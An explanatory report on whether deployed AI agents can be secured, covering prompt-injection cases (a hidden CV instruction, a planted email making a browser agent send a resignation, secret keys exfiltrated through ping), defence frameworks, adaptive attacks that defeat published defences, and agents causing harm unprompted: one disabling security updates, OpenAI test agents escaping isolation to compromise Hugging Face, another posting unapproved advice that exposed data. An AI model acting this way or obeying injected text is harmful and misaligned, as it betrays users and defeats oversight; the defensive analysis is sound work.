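# Can AI systems be secured after they are widely deployed?

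## What it means to secure an AI system already in use

In an AI agent, a language model repeatedly chooses actions and software carries them out, with little human intervention. Agents already read and answer email, edit code and operate web browsers. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with its counterparts in the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, describes their use in critical infrastructure and defence as well. No one has yet shown how to make the underlying models resist manipulation reliably. Whether organisations can still secure the agents they already run depends partly on engineering and partly on what they count as "secured", a word that vendors, researchers and security agencies use differently.

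### How an agent works

A language model takes in text and produces text, so it needs tools to open a file or send a message. A tool is a function in ordinary software that the model can call, for example to run a command, fetch a web page or send an email. The harness is the software that assembles the model's input, runs the tool calls in the model's output, and returns the results. *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a call for evidence from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines agents in nearly the same way but calls the harness "scaffolding".

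*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, handles a request. Suppose a user asks it to add a diagram to a project's documentation. The harness first builds a prompt containing the developer's instructions, a list of the available tools, a description of the working folder and the permissions in force, and finally the user's request. Each message has a role (system, developer, user or assistant, from highest to lowest priority) that indicates how much weight its content should have. The model then generates either a closing message to the user or a request for a tool call, in this case a command that prints the current documentation file. If it requests a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the file's contents to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model. This repeats, potentially hundreds of times, until the model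 produces a closing message. When the user replies, the harness includes the conversation history in the next prompt.

Whatever a tool fetches ends up in the same prompt as the developer's instructions and the user's request, which is how an outsider's text reaches the model. The model's output is only text until the harness acts on it, so software can check a request before anything happens. How much it checks varies, even within one product. Codex runs its own command-line tool in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits which files and network connections a program can reach. Tools that the user connects from outside servers run without that sandbox and have to enforce their own limits.

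### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), gives the example of a system for recruiters. The developer instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements, and the software adds each candidate's CV to the prompt. One candidate hides a line in their CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve them for interview. The developer meant the CV as data, but current models enforce no boundary between data and instructions inside a prompt, so the model may act on the hidden line as if the developer had written it.

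This is prompt injection, an attack in which the model treats text it reads as an instruction. The attack is indirect when the text is in content the system processes, such as a CV, an email or a web page, so the attacker needs no access to the system. The term dates from 2022. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) discussed a sentence that turned a translation request into a different task.

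In the recruiter's system, the harm ends with a bad score. If the developer turned it into an agent with an email tool, so that it could invite candidates by itself, a hidden line could instruct it to send the other applicants' CVs to an outside address, and the harness would have the means to send them. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a test of a similar attack on the agent in Atlas, the company's web browser. An automated attacker, a language model that OpenAI had trained to find such weaknesses, planted an email in a user's inbox with instructions to send a resignation letter to the user's chief executive. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the planted email, sent the resignation and never wrote the reply. OpenAI found the exploit in an internal exercise and used it to strengthen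 the product's defences, so the example shows how the attack works but not how often criminals succeed with it.

The two cases differ in the tools the model can call. According to David C, a developer should assume that a successful injection can do as much damage as giving the attacker direct access to all of them.

Security engineers have long called this a confused deputy problem, in which someone without a privilege manipulates a component that has it into acting on their behalf. Here, the job applicant isn't authorized to send mail from the company's account, so they get the agent, which is authorized, to send it for them. In conventional software, developers can usually fix a confused deputy once they find it. David C describes language models as "inherently confusable" and argues that developers can only make the confusion rarer and less harmful.

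The problem gets worse as the deputy gains more privileges. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners describe a hypothetical organisation that gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Other agents come to rely on the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow and uses it to change contracts and approve payments. No alert goes off, because every action runs under the agent's trusted identity and the audit log looks normal.

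### Harm without an attacker

An agent can also take harmful actions that nobody told it to take. NIST treats this as a separate category of risk from adversarial attacks and deliberately backdoored models. Even if no one has tampered with the model or poisoned the text it reads, it may still threaten a system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of an agent told to maximise a server's uptime, which disables security updates because they require a restart. This is usually called specification gaming, meaning that the agent satisfies its stated objective in a way that defeats the objective's purpose.

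The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident is a larger case. OpenAI was running agents in internal evaluations with some of the model's safeguards reduced. The agents got past their isolation through shared infrastructure and compromised systems at OpenAI and at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers from Google, NVIDIA, three American universities and two other organisations, discusses the incident as an example of agents exploiting the systems meant to confine them.

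The distinction matters when choosing defences. A filter that searches incoming text for malicious instructions won't stop an agent that disables updates to pursue its own objective, because there is no malicious text to find. A rule that blocks the agent from changing the update settings works equally well whether the cause is a malicious instruction, the agent's own objective, or a mistake by the model.

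### Three standards of "secured"

The strictest standard is a *guarantee* that a prohibited action cannot happen, whatever the model outputs. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adopts this standard and treats the model as an untrusted component. A reference monitor outside the model checks every requested action against a policy before the action runs. Even if an attacker fully controls the model's output, the paper counts no security violation if the monitor blocks the resulting request. In the recruiter's case, a rule that the agent may send email only to company addresses would keep the other applicants' CVs from leaving the company by email. The rule would not prevent the inflated score, because scoring applicants is the agent's job.

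A guarantee of this kind holds only under three conditions. The reference monitor must intercept every action that matters. The trusted computing base, the parts of the system on which its security depends, must withstand attack, including attack by the model itself. And the policy must prohibit the right things, which the paper describes as an open research problem. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, illustrates the last condition. Its approval step worked, but its policy was flawed. The policy required human approval for many commands that could send data to unknown destinations, but exempted ping, a command for testing network connections. Instructions hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and place them in the address that ping looked up, and the lookup would send the keys to the attacker.

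OpenAI works to a weaker standard, *tolerable residual risk*, under which some attacks still succeed, but they are rare enough and do little enough harm for the owner to accept. The company considers prompt injection "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'" and compares it to scams against people. It aims to make attacks increasingly difficult and costly. David C also expects some risk to remain after all mitigations, and says that a system that cannot tolerate this risk may be a poor use for a language model.

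Whether a residual risk is tolerable depends on how often a single attack works, how many attempts attackers make, and how much harm a successful attack can do. If *p* is the attack success rate, meaning the share of individual attempts that reach the attacker's goal, then the probability that at least one of *n* independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With *p* at 1%, that probability is about 63% after 100 attempts and more than 99.9% after 1,000. Real attempts are not independent, and an attacker who learns from failures should do better than the formula. So a low success rate can be acceptable for an agent that strangers rarely reach and whose mistakes do little harm, but unacceptable for one that reads every message sent to a public address and can move money.

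The remaining standard is *recoverability*, under which the owner accepts that harmful actions will sometimes happen but requires that people notice the damage, limit it and undo it. The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners lean towards this standard. Until security practices mature, they want organisations to assume that agents may behave unexpectedly and to put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. How far damage can be undone depends on the action. An owner can restore an edited file from a saved version and can probably explain away a resignation letter, but can't recall a tax return once a stranger has read it. Damage can also be hard to notice, as the clean audit log in the procurement scenario suggests. In January 2026 NIST was still asking developers how far anyone had put "undoes, rollbacks, or negations" of agents' actions into practice.

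One agent may need different standards for different actions. An owner might demand a guarantee for payments, tolerate an occasional wrong score, and rely on being able to reverse bad edits to documents.

### What wide deployment changes

A developer can choose an agent's permissions before release, but once the agent is in use, someone has already granted them, often too generously. The Australian Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings, though it needs only those of the user making the request. Removing such access may break work that people now expect the agent to do, as well as other software that relies on it. In the procurement scenario, for example, other agents had come to depend on the first one's output. The installed base, meaning the AI systems already in use with their permissions, integrations and stored data, therefore has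 to be repaired while it runs.

Repair is also harder when many parties run copies. After finding new attacks, OpenAI trained a new version of the model behind the Atlas agent and rolled it out to all Atlas users. This works when one company serves the model to everyone, but the developer of an open-weight model, whose parameters are published, cannot change or recall the copies other people run. Harnesses spread in a similar way. The code of Codex is public, and Bolin explains that users can connect it to any service with a compatible interface, so a fix to OpenAI's own models may not reach every installation of Codex.

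Wide use also gives attackers a larger target. OpenAI notes that its browser agent becomes more valuable to attack as it does more for the user, and a technique that works on one popular product may work on many users at once. David C compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the site's database. Security researchers described that attack in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on such databases and few had protected themselves. A decade of breaches led to better defaults, and the attack is now rare on websites. But SQL injection had a complete technical fix, a way of passing data to the database so that it can never run as a command. David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent.

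*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* argues that deployed agents can still be secured. If developers treat the model as untrusted and enforce limits in the software around it, a large share of known attacks will fail by design. The opposing view is that agents are useful because they act on whatever they read, so limits strict enough to make them safe would remove that usefulness. Nolan (2025), in *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas*, reports doubts about whether agents can ever operate safely across the open web.

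## Measuring what is deployed, what it can reach and how often it is attacked

An owner who accepts some residual risk has to know which agents are running, what each can read and do, and how often attackers try to manipulate them. The public evidence on all of this is poor. Much of it comes from companies that sell AI advice or AI security, and none of it counts attacks that nobody noticed.

### How many agents are running

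Large companies are adopting agents quickly. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026), an annual survey by the consulting firm McKinsey, found that 40% of respondents from organisations with more than $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents in at least one business function, up from 27% a year earlier. Among respondents from smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22%.

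McKinsey ran the survey online in May and June 2026. It received answers from 1,719 people in 97 countries and weighted them by each country's share of world economic output. Its definition of an agent is close to NIST's. The figures are based on what respondents said about their own employers. They don't count agents, so a company with one busy help-desk agent looks the same as a company with thousands.

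Tinkoff and Van der Veken lead McKinsey's AI consulting business, which profits when executives worry about falling behind. But their report also includes results that don't help sell AI consulting. Only 37% of respondents attributed any operating profit to AI, about the same as the year before. The rise among large companies is probably real, though its exact size is uncertain.

About a fifth of all respondents, and 31% of those at large companies, said their organisations were scaling coding agents. Coding agents deserve particular attention because they run commands on machines that often hold source code and secret keys, as in the case of Claude Code and the ping command.

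Companies also run agents that their security staff don't know about. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry non-profit, surveyed 418 IT and security professionals in January 2026. In the previous year, 82% had discovered at least one agent they hadn't known about, and 41% had done so more than once. Yet 68% were highly confident in their ability to see the agents they were running. The alliance's headline is that 82% of enterprises *have* unknown agents, which differs slightly from the finding because these agents had already been discovered. Token Security, which sells software for discovering agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions.

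Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) describes another survey, of 445 professionals in autumn 2025. 54% of organisations reported between 1 and 100 unapproved agents, a range too wide to be much use as a count. The answers on ownership are more informative, with only 15% of respondents saying that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner. Zenity, which sells a security platform for agents, paid for this survey and worked on its questions.

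The alliance describes the people in both surveys only as IT and security professionals from organisations of various sizes and locations, so it is hard to tell how well they represent companies in general. In the autumn survey, 43% of organisations said that more than half of their employees used agents regularly, which suggests that the sample isn't representative. That figure is hard to reconcile with McKinsey's unless many respondents counted ordinary chat assistants as agents or worked at companies unusually keen on agents. The surveys are reasonable evidence that unapproved agents are common, but an owner can't use them to estimate how many to expect.

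### Making an inventory

An organisation can learn more about its own position by finding and listing its agents than by reading surveys. Respondents to the January survey most often found unknown agents among internal automation scripts (51%) and on language-model platforms, including custom assistants and plug-ins (47%). Some also found them in software subscriptions with built-in automation (40%) and in workflows that developers had set up themselves (40%). The last two are easy to miss because a supplier may add an agent to a product the company approved years ago, and a developer may need only a script and a key.

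Credentials are another way to track agents, because an agent needs an account or a key to reach anything that matters. But many agents use an employee's account, so the logs show the employee instead. In the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organisations could not clearly distinguish the activity of agents from that of people. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that a valid credential may let an agent into a system without establishing which actions anyone has authorised, so security teams also have to verify on whose behalf the agent is acting.

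After finding an agent, the owner should record the answers to six questions in its inventory entry. The right-hand column gives the answers for an imagined version of the recruiting agent, which scores CVs and emails candidates.

| Field | What to record | Recruiting agent |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | A named person who answers for the agent and can switch it off | Head of recruitment |
| Model and harness | Which model it uses, who hosts it, who maintains the software around it | A hosted model, called from a script written in the HR department |
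| Credentials | Every account and key, with the permissions of each | The recruitment mailbox and the applicant database |
| Readable data | Everything those credentials can open | All applications from the past six years |
| Untrusted inputs | Every source that an outsider can write to | CVs, cover letters, candidates' replies |
| Possible actions | Every tool call, including indirect ways of sending data | Send email to any address, record a score |

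People are likely to fill in the data field with what the agent uses for its task. The recruiting agent needs only the applications for the current vacancy, but an attacker who succeeds with an injection can use everything the agent's credentials give access to, so the entry has to list all six years of applications. Comparing what the agent needs with what it can access also shows the owner which permissions could be removed.

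Whether an input is untrusted depends on who can write to its source, regardless of where the source is stored. If a public web form feeds a company's internal customer database, a stranger can use the form to add text that the agent will eventually read.

The field for possible actions is the hardest to complete. An email tool can obviously send data out, but so can any tool that requests web addresses, because the agent can put the data in the address. The agent can also put data in the address of an image that the user's browser loads automatically, or of a link that the user clicks.

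An inventory also goes out of date. Only 21% of respondents to the January survey had a formal process for retiring agents. An agent left running keeps its permissions and credentials long after anyone needs it. A review date in each entry would at least prompt someone to check whether the agent is still needed.

### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

A long inventory needs a way of picking out the most dangerous entries. Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, proposed looking for a combination of three capabilities:

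- access to private data;
- exposure to untrusted content;
- the ability to communicate externally in a way that could carry data out.

An attacker can trick an agent into leaking private data if the agent can receive the attacker's instructions, read the data and send it out. If the agent lacks any one of these abilities, this particular theft fails.

Willison listed 17 products and features in which researchers had demonstrated such an attack, from ChatGPT in April 2023 to Microsoft 365 Copilot and GitLab's assistant in mid-2025. The vendors fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the route through which the data left. This removed the third capability but left the model just as likely to follow an attacker's instructions.

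That repair requires one vendor to control the whole product, but many users now combine tools from different suppliers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting tools to an agent. A tool that reads private files and a tool that fetches web pages may each be harmless alone, but an agent with both has the whole trifecta. A single tool can also provide all of it. The official MCP server from GitHub, a site where developers store and share code, could read bug reports from the public, open private code repositories and publish proposed changes. An attacker could file a bug report with hidden instructions and wait for the agent to copy private code into a public proposal.

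Vendors can also let users turn off a capability for a particular task. OpenAI gave its Atlas browser a logged-out mode, in which the agent browses without the user's credentials. The agent can still read hostile pages and send requests, but it has access to far less that an attacker could steal.

The trifecta covers only the theft of data. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) builds on it to cover other damage as well. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta wants an agent to have no more than two of these properties within a session:

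- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

"Changing state" means altering something outside the conversation, such as overwriting a file or making a booking. An agent that needs all three should not act autonomously. At a minimum, a person or some other reliable check has to approve its actions.

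[A] is the same as in the trifecta, but [B] covers sensitive systems as well as private data, and [C] covers changes of state as well as outside communication. Meta applies its rule to a session, which is the work an agent does before it restarts with an empty prompt, so one agent can have different properties at different times. It might research a topic on the open web, then switch off all outside communication and open internal files. Any malicious text from the web would still be in its prompt, but the agent could no longer send the files anywhere. Outside communication has to stay off for the rest of the session, since restoring it would complete the trifecta.

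Here is how five imagined agents come out under the two rules.

| Agent | Untrusted input | Private data | Can send data out | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV scorer that only displays a score | Yes | Yes | No | Incomplete | Passes, with A and B |
| Recruiting agent that also emails candidates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Complete | Needs supervision |
| Web researcher in a clean browser with no accounts | Yes | No | Yes | Incomplete | Passes, with A and C |
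| Coding agent that reads only employees' work and changes live systems | No | Yes | Yes | Incomplete | Passes, with B and C |
| Stock agent that reads suppliers' emails and edits the stock database | Yes | No | No | Incomplete | Needs supervision |

The two rules give different results for the stock agent. It reads nothing confidential and can't send anything out, so it has only one of Willison's three capabilities. But someone posing as a supplier could send an email that makes the agent set every stock level to zero. Meta's rule covers this attack because the database is a sensitive system and the agent can change it.

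The recruiting agent has every property listed in both rules, and each fix has a drawback. The company could accept CVs only from people it already trusts, but recruiting requires considering strangers. It could take away the agent's access to real applications, but then the agent would have nothing to score. The practical choice is to restrict the email tool, either by having a person approve each message or by letting the agent choose only which candidates receive a fixed invitation. Either restriction would protect the other applicants' data, but not the scores.

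The remaining agents pass only as long as their owners have described them correctly. If the screen that displays the CV scorer's answer also loads images from outside addresses, the scorer can send data out and belongs in the row below. The coding agent no longer passes once someone pastes a customer's bug report into its prompt. For a similar agent, Meta suggests filtering every source by who wrote it and having people review material the filter wrongly blocked.

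### Attacks that need only two properties

Passing either test doesn't make an agent safe. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026), Ariel Fogel, a researcher at the security firm Pillar Security, said both tests help limit damage but warned that research had already shown attacks working with only two of the properties. The article names no study, but the hidden line in a CV would be such an attack, since it needs only a recruiter who believes the score. Meta acknowledges that its rule doesn't address misinformation in an agent's answers, which it considers less serious.

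Meta's original diagram labelled agents "safe" if they read untrusted input and can change state but have no access to anything sensitive. *New prompt injection papers* (Willison, 2025) objected that such an agent could still cause harm, though it otherwise recommended the rule as the best practical advice available. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that [B] covers every sensitive system, so an agent without [B] can change only things that don't matter to its user's security, for example inside a tight sandbox. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk".

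Ayzenberg's reply keeps the rule valid, but makes it depend mostly on [B]. If an agent classified as lacking [B] damages something important, then by this definition it had [B] all along and its owner misclassified it, so the owner has to know in advance which systems matter. The reply also covers only the user's own security. An agent with a throwaway account on a public forum might be unable to harm its owner, but an attacker could still use it to send spam to everyone else. Meta lists spam, along with agents' mistakes and excessive privileges, among the problems that its rule doesn't solve.

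The two tests are most useful for finding the agents to worry about first. The trifecta is quick to apply and identifies the most likely route for data theft. Meta's Rule of Two takes more judgement but also covers sabotage. Neither helps much when an agent does harm without an attacker. The agent that turned off security updates to keep a server running needed only access to a sensitive system and the power to change it, a combination the Rule of Two allows.

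### What attackers are doing on the public web

In April 2026, Google published a study of real prompt injections on public web pages. Its researchers used Common Crawl, an archive of monthly snapshots that each cover two to three billion pages. They first searched for familiar phrases, such as "if you are an AI" and commands to ignore earlier instructions. Most of the matches were harmless, because articles and research papers about prompt injection contain the same phrases. The researchers then used Google's Gemini model to classify the intent of each suspicious passage and check whether it fit the surrounding text. People reviewed the passages that remained.

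Much of what they found was mischief or marketing. Some site owners hid text telling AI assistants to change their tone. Others told assistants to recommend their business over competitors, and a few of these prompts were elaborate enough to look like the work of automated marketing software. Some sites tried to keep AI systems away, including one that lured them to a page that streams text forever. Some instructions were helpful, such as those asking assistants to add relevant context to their summaries.

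A few of the injections were meant to steal data, and others told the agent to delete all the files on the user's machine. The researchers thought the deletion command they examined was unlikely to succeed. They found little sign of the more advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025, and most of the malicious pages looked like individuals' experiments or pranks. But they also scanned several versions of the archive and found that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

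This growth would triple the number of pages in a year if it continued, but the figure covers only three months. Google also gave it as a percentage without the number of pages, so if the starting number was very small, a few people could have caused the rise.

The finding that attackers are unsophisticated is also uncertain, because the first stage of the search relied on well-known phrases and would have missed a skilled attacker who avoided them. Google acknowledges that the method may miss uncommon signatures. The archive also leaves out most social media and any site behind a login, and a study of web pages can't measure injections in email or shared documents. The researchers could see the injected instructions but not whether any agent had followed them.

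Security companies have reported more purposeful attempts. Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes examples that researchers at the security vendor Forcepoint found on live web pages. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42, the research arm of Palo Alto Networks, also reports injections in web content. OffSeq's *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* describes a campaign to make money. The attackers published fake documentation for a software library that doesn't exist and manipulated search results so that agents would find it. They used text invisible to human visitors to instruct the agent to pay $3, by card or in cryptocurrency.

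The small sum may be deliberate, since an agent with a spending allowance could pay it without asking for approval. If so, the attackers would need many victims to make much money. But the description mentions no victims, and companies that sell protection have a reason to publicise even failed attempts.

### Demonstrations and damage

Researchers find weaknesses in AI products far more often than they used to. NVISO's *Why the pentesting playbook doesn’t fit* (2026) cites figures from HackerOne, which runs programmes in which organisations pay outsiders to report security flaws. Valid reports of prompt injection rose by 540% in 2025, compared with 210% for AI vulnerabilities overall. These reports are demonstrations by people seeking rewards, and their number rises when companies release more AI products or more researchers look for flaws. The count shows that vulnerable products are easy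 to find, but it does not measure how often criminals exploit them.

Surveys of incidents come closer to measuring damage but have their own problems. In the Cloud Security Alliance's January survey, 65% of respondents said their organisation had experienced at least one incident involving an AI agent in the past year. According to The Paypers, the survey's figures for consequences cover only those organisations, of which 61% reported exposed data, 43% disruption to their operations and 35% financial losses. Roughly 40% of all respondents therefore reported exposed data and 23% reported financial losses.

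There are good reasons to doubt that these figures hold for companies generally, though if they did, harmful incidents would already be routine. The alliance's other survey, only a few months older, put the share with an incident at 47%. In the January survey, no respondent with an incident said it had no material consequences, which is odd because most kinds of security incident include many near misses. Perhaps respondents remembered only the serious cases, or the question led them to count only those. The published results also don't separate attacks from mistakes, so the 65% incident rate can't be read as a rate of successful prompt injection.

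Organisations may also be missing incidents. In the autumn survey, 16% of respondents were highly confident they could detect threats specific to agents, and 44% had little or no confidence. The surveys could therefore overstate the share of companies with incidents while missing some of the most serious attacks.

Individual cases give a better idea of how harm happens. Hacker Noob Tips (2026), a tutorial site and so a weak source, describes one that Meta confirmed in March 2026. An internal agent that engineers used for everyday tasks posted an answer on a company forum without anyone's approval. Its advice was wrong, and the events that followed exposed sensitive company and user data for about two hours to employees who had no right to see it. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, although nobody had attacked the agent.

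In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, the victim was another company, and again the agents caused the harm themselves, without a prompt injection from an outsider. The security researcher Johann Rehberger mentions other everyday accidents in which agents formatted hard drives or wiped a production database. These cases show that agents with enough access can do real damage, but they are poor evidence of how often attackers succeed.

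In *The Normalization of Deviance in AI* (December 2025), Willison wrote that there had been no headline-grabbing case of prompt injection causing real economic harm. This worried him, and he wondered whether anyone would care without one.

### Is a small record of harm reassuring?

One reading of this record is that the risk is tolerable. Large companies are adopting agents, and researchers have shown for years how to hijack them, yet the documented harm is small relative to the exposure. There are plausible reasons. Google notes that attackers consider whether an attack is worth the effort, and that prompt injection used to look exotic and difficult. Even hijacked agents often couldn't carry out the malicious actions reliably. Vendors have fixed most of the weaknesses that researchers reported. And a company that runs the service for all its users, as OpenAI does with Atlas, can watch for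 new attacks across all of them, so a successful technique may not work for long.

Most companies in the January survey also kept some human control. Just over half let agents act alone on low-risk tasks and had a person review the riskier ones. Another 24% kept a person involved in most tasks, and 13% ran agents fully autonomously.

In Embrace The Red's *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*, Rehberger reads the same record as a warning. He borrows the sociologist Diane Vaughan's explanation of how organisations drift away from their own safety rules. Before the Challenger disaster of 1986, engineers had data showing that seals in the space shuttle's boosters eroded in cold weather. Earlier flights had succeeded anyway, and managers came to treat the erosion as acceptable.

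Rehberger thinks companies are making the same mistake with language models by letting unreliable output trigger consequential actions. Most of the time this goes well. Someone skips a check to save time, nothing happens, and the shortcut becomes normal practice. He argues that organisations "confuse the absence of a successful attack with the presence of robust security". Competition speeds up this drift. Vendors now ship agents with warnings that the agent might compromise the user's system, which Rehberger sees as a clear example of it.

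Rehberger's claim can be tested because it predicts that the same organisations will relax their controls over time without any improvement in the underlying security. Without this prediction, the argument would fit any outcome, since harmful attacks would show that agents are dangerous and a lack of harm would show that people are becoming complacent. One survey can't show a trend, so it would help to repeat the January questions each year, especially the one about what happens when an agent exceeds its intended scope. In 2026, 38% of respondents required human approval, 24% required a log entry and only 11% blocked the action automatically.

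The two readings also differ over what the small number of known victims shows. It could mean that agents usually resist attacks, or that few competent attackers have tried. An agent that falls for one attack in ten has a 59% chance of surviving five independent attempts, and its owner might easily conclude that it is secure. If attackers became more interested and made 50 attempts, the same agent's chance of surviving them all would be about 0.5%.

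Google's findings support the second explanation. If most of the malicious pages are pranks and experiments, agents on the open web have faced few serious attacks, so a clean record is little evidence of how they would handle one. Google also expects attacks to grow in scale and sophistication, because more capable agents are more valuable targets and because attackers are using agents to automate their own work. Google has its own AI products to sell and defend, but its reasoning for this forecast doesn't depend on that.

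How much the record so far should reassure an owner therefore depends on the agent. The owner of the web research agent, which has no accounts or private files, would have little to lose even if attacks became a hundred times more common. If the recruiting agent can email anyone without approval, it has been safe mainly because nobody has tried to attack it, and its owner can't control how long that lasts.

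## Judging how far the model itself can be hardened

If a model reliably ignored hidden instructions, its owner would not have to rely on attackers staying away. Developers have been training models to do this for several years, and far fewer attacks succeed against the newest ones than against their predecessors. How much further they can improve depends partly on how language models work and partly on how well the tests imitate a determined attacker.

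### Why the fix for SQL injection doesn't carry over

David C's argument starts from the parameterised query, the technique that stops SQL injection. Suppose a website lets staff look up job applicants by surname. If the program pastes the typed text into a database command, someone can type a fragment of a command and the database will run it. With a parameterised query, the program sends a command containing an empty slot and sends the typed text separately. The database interprets the command before it fills the slot, so it treats whatever was typed as a surname to search for, even if the text is itself a command.

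A language model has no such slot. It reads the whole prompt as one sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next token. The labels that mark each message's role are tokens too. Training teaches the model to give some roles more weight than others, but doesn't guarantee that it will. This is why David C doubts that prompt injection will ever have an equivalent fix.

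The argument supports only this cautious conclusion. It shows that current models lack the known remedy, but someone may be able to build another. Engineers have added a missing boundary before. Computers kept programs and data in the same memory, which attackers long exploited, and David C himself mentions ARM processors that now tag memory by purpose and enforce the separation.

It is also hard to say where the boundary between instructions and data in a language model should go. A web developer knows in advance that a surname never needs to run as a command. But people often want an agent to act on what it reads, such as when a coding agent follows the installation steps in a project's documentation or an assistant handles the requests in a manager's email. A rule against following any instruction in fetched text would block this work along with the attacks. Even if a model could always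 identify where its text came from, it would still need a way to determine which requests to act on.

### What the impossibility proofs assume

Two preprints from 2026 try to prove that some kinds of protection are impossible. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider models in which trusted and untrusted text go through the same internal computation, nothing in the architecture permanently marks which is which, and that computation also produces decisions about tool calls and refusals. Ordinary language models meet all three conditions.

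The central step concerns an observer who sees only the model's internal representation of some text, meaning the list of numbers that stands for it, and has to guess whether the text was trusted. If both answers are equally likely beforehand, the lowest possible error rate is

½ (1 − TV)

Here TV is the total variation distance between the representations of trusted and untrusted text. It runs from 0, when the two groups are identical, to 1, when they don't overlap. A word such as "the" starts with the same representation whoever wrote it, so the groups overlap and the observer must sometimes be wrong. Pant and colleagues add that no finite amount of training can guarantee the right behaviour for the unlimited ways to encode a message. They conclude that such a model can't guarantee perfect protection by itself.

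The proof is less informative about real models than it first appears. By the time a model chooses an action, its representation of each word also reflects the surrounding text, and Pant and colleagues assume the overlap for these later representations instead of proving it. The formula also sets no minimum error rate. If TV were 0.9998, the observer would be wrong once in 10,000 guesses. The property they prove unattainable is also stricter than security requires, because it forbids any change in the model's decisions when someone encodes the same message differently. A model that refused every oddly encoded message would violate the property without helping an attacker.

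Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, study wrappers, which rewrite each prompt before the model sees it. They give every prompt a score for how badly the model would behave in response, and count the prompt as safe if the score is below a threshold. They prove that no wrapper can have all of these properties:

- similar prompts get similar rewrites;
- safe prompts pass through unchanged;
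- every rewritten prompt is safe.

To see why, suppose a series of safe prompts gets closer and closer to a prompt whose score is exactly at the threshold, and which therefore isn't safe. The wrapper leaves each safe prompt unchanged. Since similar prompts get similar rewrites, it must also leave the prompt at the threshold unchanged.

The argument assumes a continuous space of prompts, in which one can move from safe to unsafe without a jump, but real prompts consist of separate words. For finite sets of prompts, Bhatt and colleagues prove instead that a wrapper which makes everything safe must turn some different prompts into the same one and so lose information. They checked their proofs by computer, which confirms the logic but not that the assumptions fit real systems.

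Many real defences are outside the theorem's scope. The theorem doesn't apply to a detector that rejects suspicious messages, because such a detector treats two similar prompts very differently if one is just above its cut-off and the other just below. Bhatt and colleagues also exclude training, new architectures, checks on the model's output and human review. A prompt exactly at the threshold may do very little harm, so to prove that clearly unsafe prompts get through, Bhatt and colleagues have to assume the score rises steeply beyond the threshold.

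Together, the proofs are a good reason to distrust any vendor who promises that an ordinary model or a rewriting filter will provide perfect protection. But only experiments can measure whether attacks will succeed once in ten attempts or once in a million.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Developers often test a defence against a fixed list of known attacks. A real attacker can study the defence and design a new attack to beat it, called an adaptive attack. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) ran adaptive attacks against 12 published defences, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

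Their automated attacks all repeat the same loop of proposing a text, trying it, scoring the result and revising. One method uses the model's internal calculations to work out which changes in wording would help. Another uses reinforcement learning to train a language model to write attacks, rewarding it for the ones that work. A third keeps a pool of promising attacks and has a language model vary them. The team also ran an online competition in which more than 500 people wrote attacks by hand.

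Two of the defences target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get harmful answers out of the model. The adaptive attacks beat these two in 96% to 100% of cases. The other ten defences target prompt injection. The percentages in the table are shares of attacked tasks, and the attacker could try many times on each task.

| Approach | Defence | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Marking or repeating trusted text | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% for both |
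| Training the model to ignore instructions in data | StruQ | Every case tested |
| | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Detecting malicious text | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% for each |
| | PIGuard | 71% |
| Checking with information hidden from the attacker | Data Sentinel | Bypassed in every case |
| | MELON | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |

Spotlighting uses special markers to separate trusted text from the rest, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Both aim to keep the model focused on that request. They held known attacks to a success rate as low as 1%, but failed when the attacker presented the malicious action as a necessary step in the user's task, because a model that accepts this claim will take the step to complete the task.

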